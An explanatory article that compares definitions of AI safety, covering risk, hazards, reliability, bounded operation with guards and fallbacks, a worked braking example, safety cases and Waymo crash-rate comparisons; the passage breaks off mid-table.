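# What it means for an AI system to be safe: operation within limits, good performance, or understanding

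## What safety, risk and reliability mean

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It covers narrow tools, such as software that reads medical scans or steers a car, and general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and the agents that use those models to carry out multi-step tasks. Engineers, regulators and AI developers often mean different things when they call a system safe. Some mean that it stays within limits someone has set for it. Others mean that it makes fewer harmful mistakes than whatever it replaces, or that people understand how it works.

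Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering, which took shape after the Second World War around nuclear power, civil aviation, chemical plants and ballistic missiles. Writers on AI sometimes use its terms differently from engineers and from each other. The glossary in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda on which more than 100 conference participants gave feedback, notes that different authors use definitions that are not equivalent.

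### A definition and its parts

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and then examines the definition part by part.

*Use* puts the system in its surroundings. Habli treats safety as a property of the whole setting in which an algorithm runs, including other software, the hardware, the road or hospital ward, the people and the local politics. The safety of a diagnostic model can't be judged from the model alone, because it can differ between a clinic whose doctors can spot biased outputs and a hospital that relies on the model to make up for missing staff. According to *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, software cannot be unsafe by itself; harm arises when it moves something in the world or when a person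 acts on its output.

*Causation* can be direct, as when a learned controller drives a car, or indirect, as when a clinician makes the final decision after reading a model's recommendation. Habli traces causes as far back as the people who collected the training data. He wants analysts to reason forwards to anticipate accidents, and backwards to explain them and hold someone to account. He thinks the opacity of current AI makes both harder.

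In safety engineering, *harm* used to mean mainly physical injury, and secondarily damage to property. Engineers later added psychological and environmental damage. People who discuss AI tend to add discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Harm, then, is damage to people, property, the environment or society that an evaluator counts. Two evaluators who count different harms can agree on every fact about a chatbot and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe.

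Some harm is intended, such as a surgeon's incision, and the expected benefit may justify it. Habli calls unintended harm a safety accident or incident, and malicious harm a security event.

A *hazard* comes between a system and the harm it might cause. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for the most capable AI models, uses a common definition, "potential source of harm". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, objects to such definitions because almost every state of a system could lead to harm. An aeroplane in the air might crash, for example, but advising its designer to keep it on the ground is no use. She reserves the word for states that the system should never be in and that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. By her definition, the hazard is flying too close to a mountain, rather than the mountain itself.

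A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. The Carnegie Mellon chapter gives the example of a delivery robot that travels too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot could do this on an empty pavement without hurting anyone.

*Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and Habli defines it technically as the product of the two. By that definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 injuries equals a one-in-ten chance of one injury, since both come to 0.1 expected injuries, though many people would accept the second and refuse the first. Engineers seldom know the likelihood precisely, and the Carnegie Mellon chapter recommends coarse labels such as "very unlikely" and "severe" for deciding which hazards to tackle first.

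Habli goes further and calls risk a social construct, because it depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data or how people will use the tool. For a model that reads traffic signs, an analyst can name a hazard (misreading a "slow down" sign in fog) and try to estimate how often it will arise. But developers of general-purpose models often avoid stating any context of use, and the companies that deploy the models frequently cannot inspect them or their training data. The analyst then has no defined set of situations in which to estimate how often a hazard will arise.

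Harm can rarely be avoided completely, so much depends on what counts as *unacceptable*. Habli asks to whom it is unacceptable, and given what else. He regards both as social questions that no calculation can settle, whoever sets the acceptable level, and he wants the people exposed to the risk, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision.

The definition does not mention the last element, *confidence*. Habli derives it from "freedom", which is rarely certain, so anyone who claims it should say how sure they are. With AI, the main obstacle is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more knowledge could in principle reduce. For example, if nobody has tried a sign-reading model in snow, its error rate there is uncertain, but a season of trials would reduce that uncertainty. Testing the model will not remove a different kind of uncertainty, such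 as whether a lorry will hide a particular sign tomorrow.

Engineers often justify their confidence in a system with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli likes the format because it exposes assumptions to criticism. Leveson is much less keen, because she thinks people who write safety cases often start from the belief that the system is safe and collect evidence for it, when they should be looking for ways in which it is unsafe. Her complaint is about how people write safety cases, so a writer who looked for counter-evidence could avoid it. It does mean that a regulator can learn rather little from the existence of a safety case alone.

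### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

People most often confuse safety with reliability. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. This definition assumes there is a specification, a written statement of what a system must do or must never do. A component that meets its specification has not failed, however bad the consequences. For example, a car's brakes are still reliable if they work as specified but the driver brakes too late and hits the car in front.

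Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Habli's definition is slightly different because it concerns risk. A plant that has run for ten years without an accident might still count as unsafe by his definition, having avoided accidents only by luck.

Leveson uses a pressure tank to distinguish reliability from safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, so it is more reliable, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. In terms of the product above, the extra strength lowers the likelihood and raises the severity, so the risk could rise or fall. The Carnegie Mellon chapter retells the example with thicker walls around flammable gas and adds a valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high. The valve keeps the pressure below the level at which a rupture would do serious harm, which makes the system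 safer even if the walls stay thin.

A relief valve keeps a tank from bursting by letting the contents escape, and whether the escape is harmless depends on what was in the tank and who is nearby. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident involving such a release at a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm.

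Catalyst had just entered a reactor, and the control computer was starting to increase the cooling water, when a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. The cooling water flow stayed low and the reactor overheated. Its contents escaped into the atmosphere through the relief valve, even though every component, including the valve, had worked as intended.

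The Mars Polar Lander crashed for a similar reason. Its landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected. The software was required to treat these signals as touchdown, so it shut down the descent engines too early.

Unreliable things can also be safe. A fail-safe machine enters a harmless state when it breaks down. An operator who ignores a written procedure because following it would cause an accident is, strictly speaking, behaving unreliably.

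The American military learned to separate the two properties through accidents. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be explained that way. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles had blown up in their silos. In one silo accident from the period, the designers of the missile elevator had allowed for the weight of a fuelled missile when raising it but had not considered that a crew might need to lower one. System safety, the branch of engineering in which Leveson works, came out of these missile programmes. Its practitioners look for hazards in the design of the whole system, including hazards that arise when nothing has failed, and treat safety as a constraint on how a system may pursue its goals.

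A good deal of research on "safe" machine learning is, in these terms, research on reliability. The Carnegie Mellon chapter puts both accuracy and robustness under that heading. A model *f* is robust at an input *x* if every input *x′* within a small distance ε of it gets the same answer:

d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Knowing this is useful when a model's camera may be dirty. But a classifier that labels every image a stop sign satisfies the condition perfectly, even though it would be unfit for use in a car.

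Leveson points out that where there are no requirements, stated or assumed, there can be no failure and hence no unreliability. The Carnegie Mellon chapter describes machine-learned models as lacking meaningful functional specifications. If that is right, reliability in the strict sense is undefined for many models, and accuracy on a set of test cases is used as a substitute. Habli uses the term "under-specificity" for the gap between what people want from an AI system and the concrete specification its developers work from.

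The Singapore AI Safety Institute distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means giving grounds for believing that a system meets its specification. Validation means making sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. The computer at the English reactor would have passed verification, because the problem was in its specification.

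### How researchers use the word

On 26 February 2025, researchers from control theory, formal verification, machine learning and language processing met at the University of Pennsylvania for a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur. One working group had to define safety. According to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants could not point to a single concise definition, and they sorted the definitions in use into three rough groups.

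The first group defines safety in terms of the system's states, for example that a car never exceeds the speed limit or a quadrotor never touches the ceiling. Participants also included vaguer definitions in this group, such as avoiding catastrophic failures, and empirical measures, such as miles driven without an accident. The mixture is odd. Anyone can check at any moment whether a car is within the speed limit, while accident-free miles are a track record, and a car could have a good record while breaking the limit every day.

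The second group defines a system as safe if it withstands inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead it. Some authors would call this security instead. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, using the example of a message sent over a noisy channel. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. But an intelligent opponent can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs cryptography with a secret key. The example is fair evidence that the two problems need different tools. It gives less reason to separate them when measuring harm, because a car crash hurts a passenger just as much whether the cause was hijacking or a software fault, and the paper itself describes security breaches as a cause of safety failures.

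In the third group, safety with respect to people, a system is safe if it can communicate its expected behaviour, its reasoning and its limitations. Participants gave the example of a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons, which they thought should count as unsafe. This does not follow directly from Habli's definition. Someone using that definition would have to add that wrong reasons make later errors more likely, or that they lower the confidence anyone can have in the system. Both are plausible claims about risk, but they need their own evidence.

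The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. One bad driver does less harm than a fleet of vehicles that share faulty decision-making software.

### What counts as AI safety research

Philosophers have also argued over what makes research count as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, which they defend, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals mainly or only with catastrophic risks from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering.

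They judge each conception by whether it explains what unites the field's central research programmes and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first test because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special tie to catastrophe. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text.

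Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument against the Engineering Conception starts with a dilemma. If calling AI safety a branch of engineering only means that both aim to reduce harm, the Engineering Conception is the same as the Safety Conception. If it means more, it must mean that work counts as AI safety only when it uses the distinctive methods of safety engineering. But plenty of work that aims to reduce harm uses other methods, including philosophical arguments that intelligent agents would tend to accumulate resources whatever their goals, conceptual work on what it means to align AI with human values, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. A research community that adopted the Engineering Conception would automatically give such work low priority and leave the people doing it out of policy discussions. Developers could claim to be committed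 to safety while ignoring everything outside engineering.

A year earlier, Habli had given an answer similar to the engineers'. He wants AI safety to be "expansive and specific". It should cover every kind of harm, from social bias to physical accidents, and build on the established methods of safety-critical industries, because those methods help people control physical and psychological harm. On this view, researchers with a wide notion of harm know what to worry about, but they still need a way to find hazards, estimate risks and check that the protections work.

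The two positions are closer than they seem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to using engineering methods as the test of what counts as AI safety, and Habli does not propose such a test. System safety, as Leveson describes it, includes zoning laws around chemical plants and government approval of their designs as well as hardware, so a licensing scheme for AI models would fit within it. Purely philosophical work is harder to include. However, Leveson acknowledges that no tools exist for identifying hazards and that doing so takes expertise and subjective judgement, so an argument that capable agents will tend to seize resources might contribute to that task.

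The engineers have a point about priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research ranked by how much it is expected to reduce harm, which requires someone to estimate that reduction. Hazard analysis and risk assessment are among the few methods in use for making such estimates, even if they work poorly when nobody can state what a system is for.

People who agree on the boundaries of the field can still disagree about what makes a particular system safe, and they tend to hold one of three conceptions. The first is safety as operation within set limits, where a system is safe if it stays within the conditions and permissions set for it and does little harm when it fails. The second is safety as good performance, where a system is safe if it does its task with less harm than the alternative, often a human. The third is safety as understanding, where a system is safe if people know how it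 produces its outputs well enough to predict what it will do in untested cases.

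## Safety as operation within set limits

Bounded operation means running a system only under the stated conditions in which it is meant and approved to work, called its operating domain, and within enforced limits on what it may do. People who define safety this way consider it separate from how well the AI inside the system does its job.

### Guarding a component instead of trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical computing, make the fullest case for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They start with how rarely a critical system is allowed to fail. A commercial aircraft may have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and testing alone cannot show that it meets this target. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the best they can predict is a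 roughly even chance that it will run for another *n* without failing. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Aircraft makers avoid this problem by studying the design until they are confident that few or no faults remain, so that a feasible amount of testing is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently do this for a neural network, because training sets its millions or billions of internal weights and no engineer can explain in detail how they produce its behaviour. They conclude that engineers should trust the AI as little as possible and rely on something simpler for safety.

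They call the simpler component a guard. It has a monitor that checks whether the system is still within its limits, and it can start a fallback (a simpler behaviour such as stopping) when the system reaches a limit. In their example, an AI flies an unmanned aircraft, which counts as safe as long as it stays inside a stated block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI if the aircraft breaks the limit. The AI may choose poor routes or misread its camera, but the assurance that the aircraft will stay in its airspace depends on the navigation and guidance systems, which engineers already know how to verify.

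The guard also has an easier job than the AI. To verify the AI directly, engineers would have to show that it behaves acceptably in every situation it could meet, whereas a guard only has to check the current one. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) points out that guards suit tasks where producing an answer is hard and checking one is simple. For example, planning a good flight path is difficult, but checking whether a path leaves the permitted airspace takes only a little geometry.

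Suppose the AI tries to leave the airspace once in 100 hours and the guard fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the aircraft escapes once in a million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against relying on this multiplication, because some situations are hard for every component and no feasible test can establish independence. They prefer to argue that a guard can be so simple, and engineers can verify it so thoroughly, that it probably contains no faults. A guard without faults would do what its designers required however often the AI misbehaved.

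Engineers have long used similar methods outside AI to put commercial off-the-shelf software, or "software of uncertain pedigree", into critical equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast their approach with attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They accept that both approaches have merit and that most real systems will combine them.

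### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

Leveson's theory of safety supports the same approach but covers much more than guards. In *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare and other complex systems, she writes that engineers prevent losses by controlling both what each component does and how the components interact. A hospital laboratory can analyse a specimen correctly and still contribute to harm if the result doesn't reach the physician properly. She considers such communication failures harder to prevent than errors in the analysis.

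According to Leveson, variation in how people or software behave matters for safety only when it takes behaviour outside safe boundaries, and a good design keeps the system safe even then. This leaves an AI component a good deal of freedom. A drone can take a different route each day without being less safe, as long as every route stays inside the fence.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Dobbe uses crime-prediction software to show why it is not sufficient. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass technical tests for bias. But if police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and the arrest records may train the next model. A developer who examines only the model will miss this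 fault, which lies in how the police use the predictions.

The fenced drone shows why the AI itself does not need to be highly reliable. People can tolerate an unreliable AI pilot only because a separate guard enforces the limit, and that guard has to work nearly every time. Bounded operation therefore requires high reliability from the guard instead of the AI, and engineers can achieve it there.

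Another lesson is to explain accidents by missing or broken constraints instead of chains of events. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot feature hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The chain of events was that the lorry crossed and neither Autopilot nor Brown noticed it or braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board also blamed the design, which allowed a driver to stop paying attention for long periods, and found that the car could not have identified the crossing lorry.

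Dobbe infers which constraints were missing. Tesla could have made crossing lorries detectable or restricted the vision system to situations where its errors could not lead to a hazard. In either case, the car needed better protection against drivers who stopped paying attention. Restricting the vision system would be the simplest form of bounded operation, greatly reducing the danger of a car that can't recognise crossing traffic by limiting the system to roads that have none.

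Dobbe also objects to defining safety as a low probability of harm. Training makes desirable outputs more likely but doesn't rule out dangerous ones, and it combines many different dangerous scenarios into a single score without anyone having to name them. He wants engineers to expect the model to fail and to examine most closely whatever takes over when it does.

Supporters of defining safety as operation within set limits disagree about how much to rely on probabilities. Leveson does not emphasise them and regards their accuracy in complex systems as controversial, while Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance as a justified claim that failures will stay below some rate. The disagreement probably matters least for a relief valve or a navigation unit, which have long service records. It matters more when the limit depends on people, because any figure for the chance that a driver is watching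 the road would be largely a guess.

### From hazard analysis to fallback and back

Building a bounded system begins with *hazard analysis*. Engineers list the hazards, such as a drone flying outside its airspace, work out how each could come about, and then decide what to do about it. Leveson ranks eliminating a hazard first, making it rarer second, and limiting the damage third. In hospitals, for example, staff sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line. Connectors of different shapes make this mistake impossible, while policies and training only make it less common. It also helps if staff can detect and reverse a wrong connection before it does serious harm, but preventing it is much better.

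In this ranking, a guard is often the second choice. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track instead of sharing its route with cars and pedestrians, so it would not need a sophisticated AI to recognise them. Protective equipment, by contrast, adds new ways to fail. Engineers who fit a fire suppression system must also consider what happens when it breaks down.

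Mistakes in setting the limits are the most dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The people responsible for its safety had not dealt with the possible failure of that sensor. This record supports bounded operation in that it suggests engineers can build what they specify, but it also means that a guard that works perfectly can enforce the wrong limit.

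Next, engineers define the *operating domain*. For a car, it may cover the type of road, the area, the range of speeds, the weather and the time of day. A narrower domain has fewer hazards, and driving on a motorway or in a traffic jam is easier than driving through a city. But something has to recognise when the car is leaving its domain, or the limits depend on the driver following them. Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance for that recognition too. A change with no clear sign, such as a kind of scene that was missing from the training data, is harder to recognise, and there are separate methods for detecting it.

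Within the domain, engineers define a *safe set* of states in which the system is still safe. The domain describes conditions around the system, such as rain, while the safe set describes the system's own situation, such as its distance from an obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby, who call roughly the same thing a "viability domain", point out that a few outside measurements are often enough to define one. A vet can monitor an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate, and operators can monitor a reactor core by its flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. Neither needs a detailed model of what is going on inside, which makes the idea attractive for neural networks.

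The *monitor* repeatedly compares the current state with the safe set while the system runs. Dobbe gives four conditions that any controller must meet, which are also a useful checklist for a guard. The controller must have a goal that includes the constraints it must enforce, be able to affect the system, observe the system's state, and use a model of how the system behaves. The drone's guard needs the fence's location, authority over the controls, measurements of the aircraft's position, and a model of how sharply the aircraft can turn.

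Dobbe applies the conditions to government as well as machinery. Dutch authorities used a risk-classification system to look for benefits fraud and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. In his analysis, the system relied on illegitimate inputs, did not model how an accusation would affect a family, and had no safeguards. A proper analysis would have led to a constraint against unjustified accusations, backed by a way for families to contest them. This fallback is a legal procedure, which is much harder to test than a brake.

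When the state gets too close to the edge of the safe set, the guard starts the *fallback*. Dobbe repeats Leveson's list of ways a controller can go wrong at this point. It can take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop acting too late or too soon, as when an emergency brake releases while the car is still moving.

The final step is the *return* to normal operation, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe with a model of four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A good guard catches an error and brings the system back to OK before anything fails. If it can't, it steers the system towards a safe failure. For example, a faulty train stops and leaves service for repair before it runs again. A drone's designers have to decide when the AI gets the controls back. If it gets them back a metre inside the fence, it may fly straight out again, so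 a sensible rule would require a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away.

Monitors can also give early warning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car that should keep at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often breaks that rule, even without hitting anyone, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the safety case for the cars may be wrong.

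### A worked example: braking for an obstacle

Control engineers often define a safe set by a function *h* of the system's state *x*. The state is inside the set as long as

h(x) ≥ 0

and the guard's job is to make sure that *h* never becomes negative.

Take a car that is approaching a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of its distance from the obstacle, *d*, and its speed, *v*. If the brakes slow the car at a constant rate *a*, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The designers also want it to stop at least *m* metres short, so they define

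h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a) − m

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. With a margin of 10 m, *h* reaches zero when the obstacle is 50 m away.

The guard cannot wait that long, because there is a delay between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes bite. If the delay is 0.5 s, the car travels another 10 m at full speed. The fallback must therefore start at

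d = 40 + 10 + 10 = 60 m

At 60 m, *h* equals 10. It falls to zero during the delay and stays there while the car brakes, because every metre travelled shortens the remaining stopping distance by a metre. The car stops 10 m from the obstacle. If the guard started only when *h* reached zero, at 50 m, the car would stop just as it touched the obstacle.

These figures assume a perfect distance sensor. If the sensor can overstate the distance by up to 5 m, the obstacle may be only 60 m away when the sensor reads 65 m, so the guard has to act at that reading.

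They also assume a dry road. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 80 m, and the fallback must start at 100 m even with a perfect sensor. A guard that still used the dry-road figure would start at 60 m and hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The designers can always use the wet-road distance, which makes the car very cautious in good weather, or they can exclude wet roads from the operating domain and make sure the car can tell when a road is wet.

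The calculation leaves out the AI's driving skill but includes the distance to the obstacle, so the guard needs a source for that distance. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car's radar first registered her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never worked out a path for her. At the example's speed of 20 m/s, a car covers 112 m in 5.6 seconds, nearly twice the distance at which the fallback must start. The software had enough time, and an extra 5 m of margin does not protect against such errors in classifying an object and predicting its path.

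For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can fully verify from guards that depend on machine learning to detect their surroundings. The drone's guard needs only the drone's position, but a car's guard needs a picture of the road. If that picture comes from the same AI that drives the car, the guard will also miss any pedestrian the AI misses. Their argument is therefore very strong for fences, cages around robots and dedicated tracks. They acknowledge that it is weaker on open roads. A simple radar that brakes for anything ahead would not need machine learning, but it would cover only some hazards. A US government study they cite sorted accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and forward collisions make up only some of them.

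### Limits as a claim in a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give this conception of safety a standard written form in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims made in safety cases. One type, the envelope-constrained claim, has the form "System X is safe so long as it operates within a validated failure envelope". It also includes a promise that the system will move to a safe state when it leaves the envelope, for example by halting, running in a reduced mode or handing over to a person.

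For the car, such a claim might be that it is safe on dry roads at speeds up to 20 m/s, so long as its sensor puts every obstacle in its path more than 65 m away and it brakes to a stop when a reading falls to that distance. An assessor could then ask for evidence that the brakes achieve 5 m/s², that they respond within half a second, that the sensor is never more than 5 m out, that the car recognises a wet road, and that no obstacle goes unnoticed. The last would be by far the hardest to support. One advantage of writing the claim this way is that whoever makes it has to state its weakest assumption.

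Lee and colleagues list some related claims that are easy to confuse with it. A plain constrained claim gives only the conditions for safe use, such as text-only inputs from internal sources and authorised employees as users. It doesn't cover what happens if somebody breaks those conditions. A capability-limited claim rests on things the system cannot do. If an AI has no way to send commands to industrial equipment, for example, nobody needs a monitor to catch it sending a dangerous one. Leveson's preference for eliminating hazards would favour a capability-limited claim wherever the system can do its work without the missing ability.

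An envelope-constrained claim is worth little if nobody checks whether the system stays within its envelope. In the literature that Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most 10% of studies linked their claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. They also note that many organisations build on models owned by other companies, which may update them without notice. An update should make little difference if a separate guard enforces the envelope, as with the drone's fence. But if the developers based the envelope on conditions in which the old model did well in tests, they no longer have that evidence for the new one. This problem is common with language-model agents, as is the more basic difficulty of saying what their limits should be.

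### Systems that stop too often

Critics can fairly say that if safety means staying within limits, the safest system is one that never does anything. A parked car, for example, keeps *h* above zero for as long as it stays parked. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) make a milder version of this point in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*. They observe that replacing an AI with a traditional system whenever it crosses a safety threshold works across many applications but limits what the AI can do.

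Part of the reply is that safety was never meant to be the only requirement. Leveson notes that every complex system has several goals and that designers must trade them against each other. A transport company can require its shuttle to stay within its limits and also to arrive on time, and a shuttle that never moves fails the second requirement. Keeping the requirements separate lets anyone see how much punctuality the company is giving up for a wider margin, which an average score for "good driving" would hide.

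Designers can also reduce the number of stops. Nuclear power stations have a control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that brings it back when it drifts towards the edge of its safe operating range, and a shutdown system that guarantees a safe shutdown if the other two fail. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them rare.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars. Suppose the main AI detects an object in the road, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency guard, which cannot identify the object, would slam on the brakes at the last moment. A second AI, built separately and designed only for safety, would treat the object as an unknown obstruction and change lanes early. If the second AI misses the object, the emergency guard still brakes and the passengers get a jolt.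 The designers therefore rely on the second AI only for comfort and convenience, so fairly modest evidence for it is enough.

Slowing down is another alternative to stopping. At 10 m/s, the car in the braking example doesn't need to start its fallback until it is 25 m from the obstacle, so a guard that lowers the speed in a crowded street can let the car keep driving. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several guards for different conditions, perhaps radar with emergency braking in heavy traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways. The cameras would use conventional software instead of machine learning.

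A drawback of these arrangements is that the main AI has to allow for the guard's behaviour, and will sometimes reject a safe, efficient manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brake. Only operating data from particular vehicles could show how many needless stops remain.

The critics' example also wrongly assumes that a stationary car is always safe. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders, and a car that stops in front of a fire engine can contribute to serious harm without touching anyone. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops and whose harm the evaluator counts. A safe set that includes every stationary position is badly drawn and should be redrawn to exclude the dangerous ones.

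### Systems with no safe stop

Some systems have no harmless state to switch to. An aircraft in flight cannot halt and wait for help. Shutting down a reactor can be complex and require expert operators, as at Fukushima. Leveson notes that in medicine, withholding treatment can be at least as dangerous as giving a high-risk treatment.

Supporters of bounded operation answer that a fallback has to be a simpler and better understood way of keeping the system inside its safe set, but it need not stop the system. At the fence, the drone's guidance system leaves the engine on and steers the aircraft to keep it in its airspace. An airliner's equivalent is a basic control mode that can carry the flight to a landing.

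The answer is sound, but an aircraft's fallback is much more demanding than the car's. The car in the braking example needs its brakes for four seconds, while an aircraft's fallback may have to work for hours. Bloomfield and Rushby say a typical requirement is a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour, "sustained for 20 hours". Civil aviation rules also require that no single fault lead to catastrophe, so the designers need spare sensors, computers and actuators as well as a simple control program.

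False alarms are also more serious where every available action carries some danger. A car that brakes for a shadow usually loses a few seconds, but when MCAS pushed a 737 MAX's nose down because of a faulty sensor, the intervention itself was the hazard. In such settings, a guard needs good evidence before it overrides whoever is in control, and gathering that evidence takes time.

Designers often make a human the fallback, which can work if the person is alert and has enough time. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 20 m/s covers 200 m before that happens, so the warning must come far earlier than the 60 m at which automatic braking would start. The driver may also not be watching at all, as the Williston crash showed. Dobbe repeats Leveson's lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's working environment. A manufacturer that relies on a driver to step in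 therefore has to design the car to keep the driver ready.

Some harms have no adequate fallback. Bloomfield and Rushby say that plans for recovering after a failure do not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible or the system is too important to fail, though early warnings and reports of near misses can still help people impose controls in time. In these cases, the limit has to apply before the system enters the dangerous situation. For example, an airline with no safe way to fly through a storm can keep the aircraft on the ground until the storm passes.

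## Safety as good performance

While engineers improve self-driving cars, people keep driving, and their crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. If self-driving cars would have killed fewer people, keeping them off the road also leads to deaths, and people who define safety as good performance want to count those deaths.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of this conception argue that people want limits on a machine, or an explanation of how it works, because they expect these to reduce harm. In their view, if someone can measure the harm directly, that measurement should decide whether the machine is safe. Suppose the doctors at a hospital miss ten cancers in every 1,000 scans and a model misses six, with no more false alarms. Nobody can explain how the model reads a scan, and no separate device checks it. If the hospital refuses to use the model, it will miss four more cancers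 per 1,000 scans, so by this measure the refusal makes its patients less safe.

This reasoning also deals with the parked car that scores perfectly on a test of staying within limits. The car harms nobody, but the people it would have carried travel some other way, and the comparison includes the risks of those trips.

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, estimates that introducing self-driving cars when they are merely better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The total is large because so many people die on the roads. If 35,200 people die each year, cars that did all the driving and were 10% safer would save about 3,500 lives a year. No real fleet could take over all the driving that fast. Any such estimate depends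 on how quickly the cars spread and improve, and it assumes that somebody knows they are better than human drivers.

### Waymo's record

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which has carried the public in cars without drivers since 2020. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared each with human benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on US crash reports from self-driving cars, Jang (2026) reports that the study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and that single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

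Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. For each city, its researchers calculate the human crash rate on the kinds of road the robotaxis use, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both cities. The researchers also raise the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

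On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The published percentages and differences imply that the last figure is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers. A count of three is compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 (the exact 95% interval for a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events). If the benchmark is exact, that corresponds to a true reduction of between 85% and 99%.

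The reductions also vary by type of crash. The figures below are for crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
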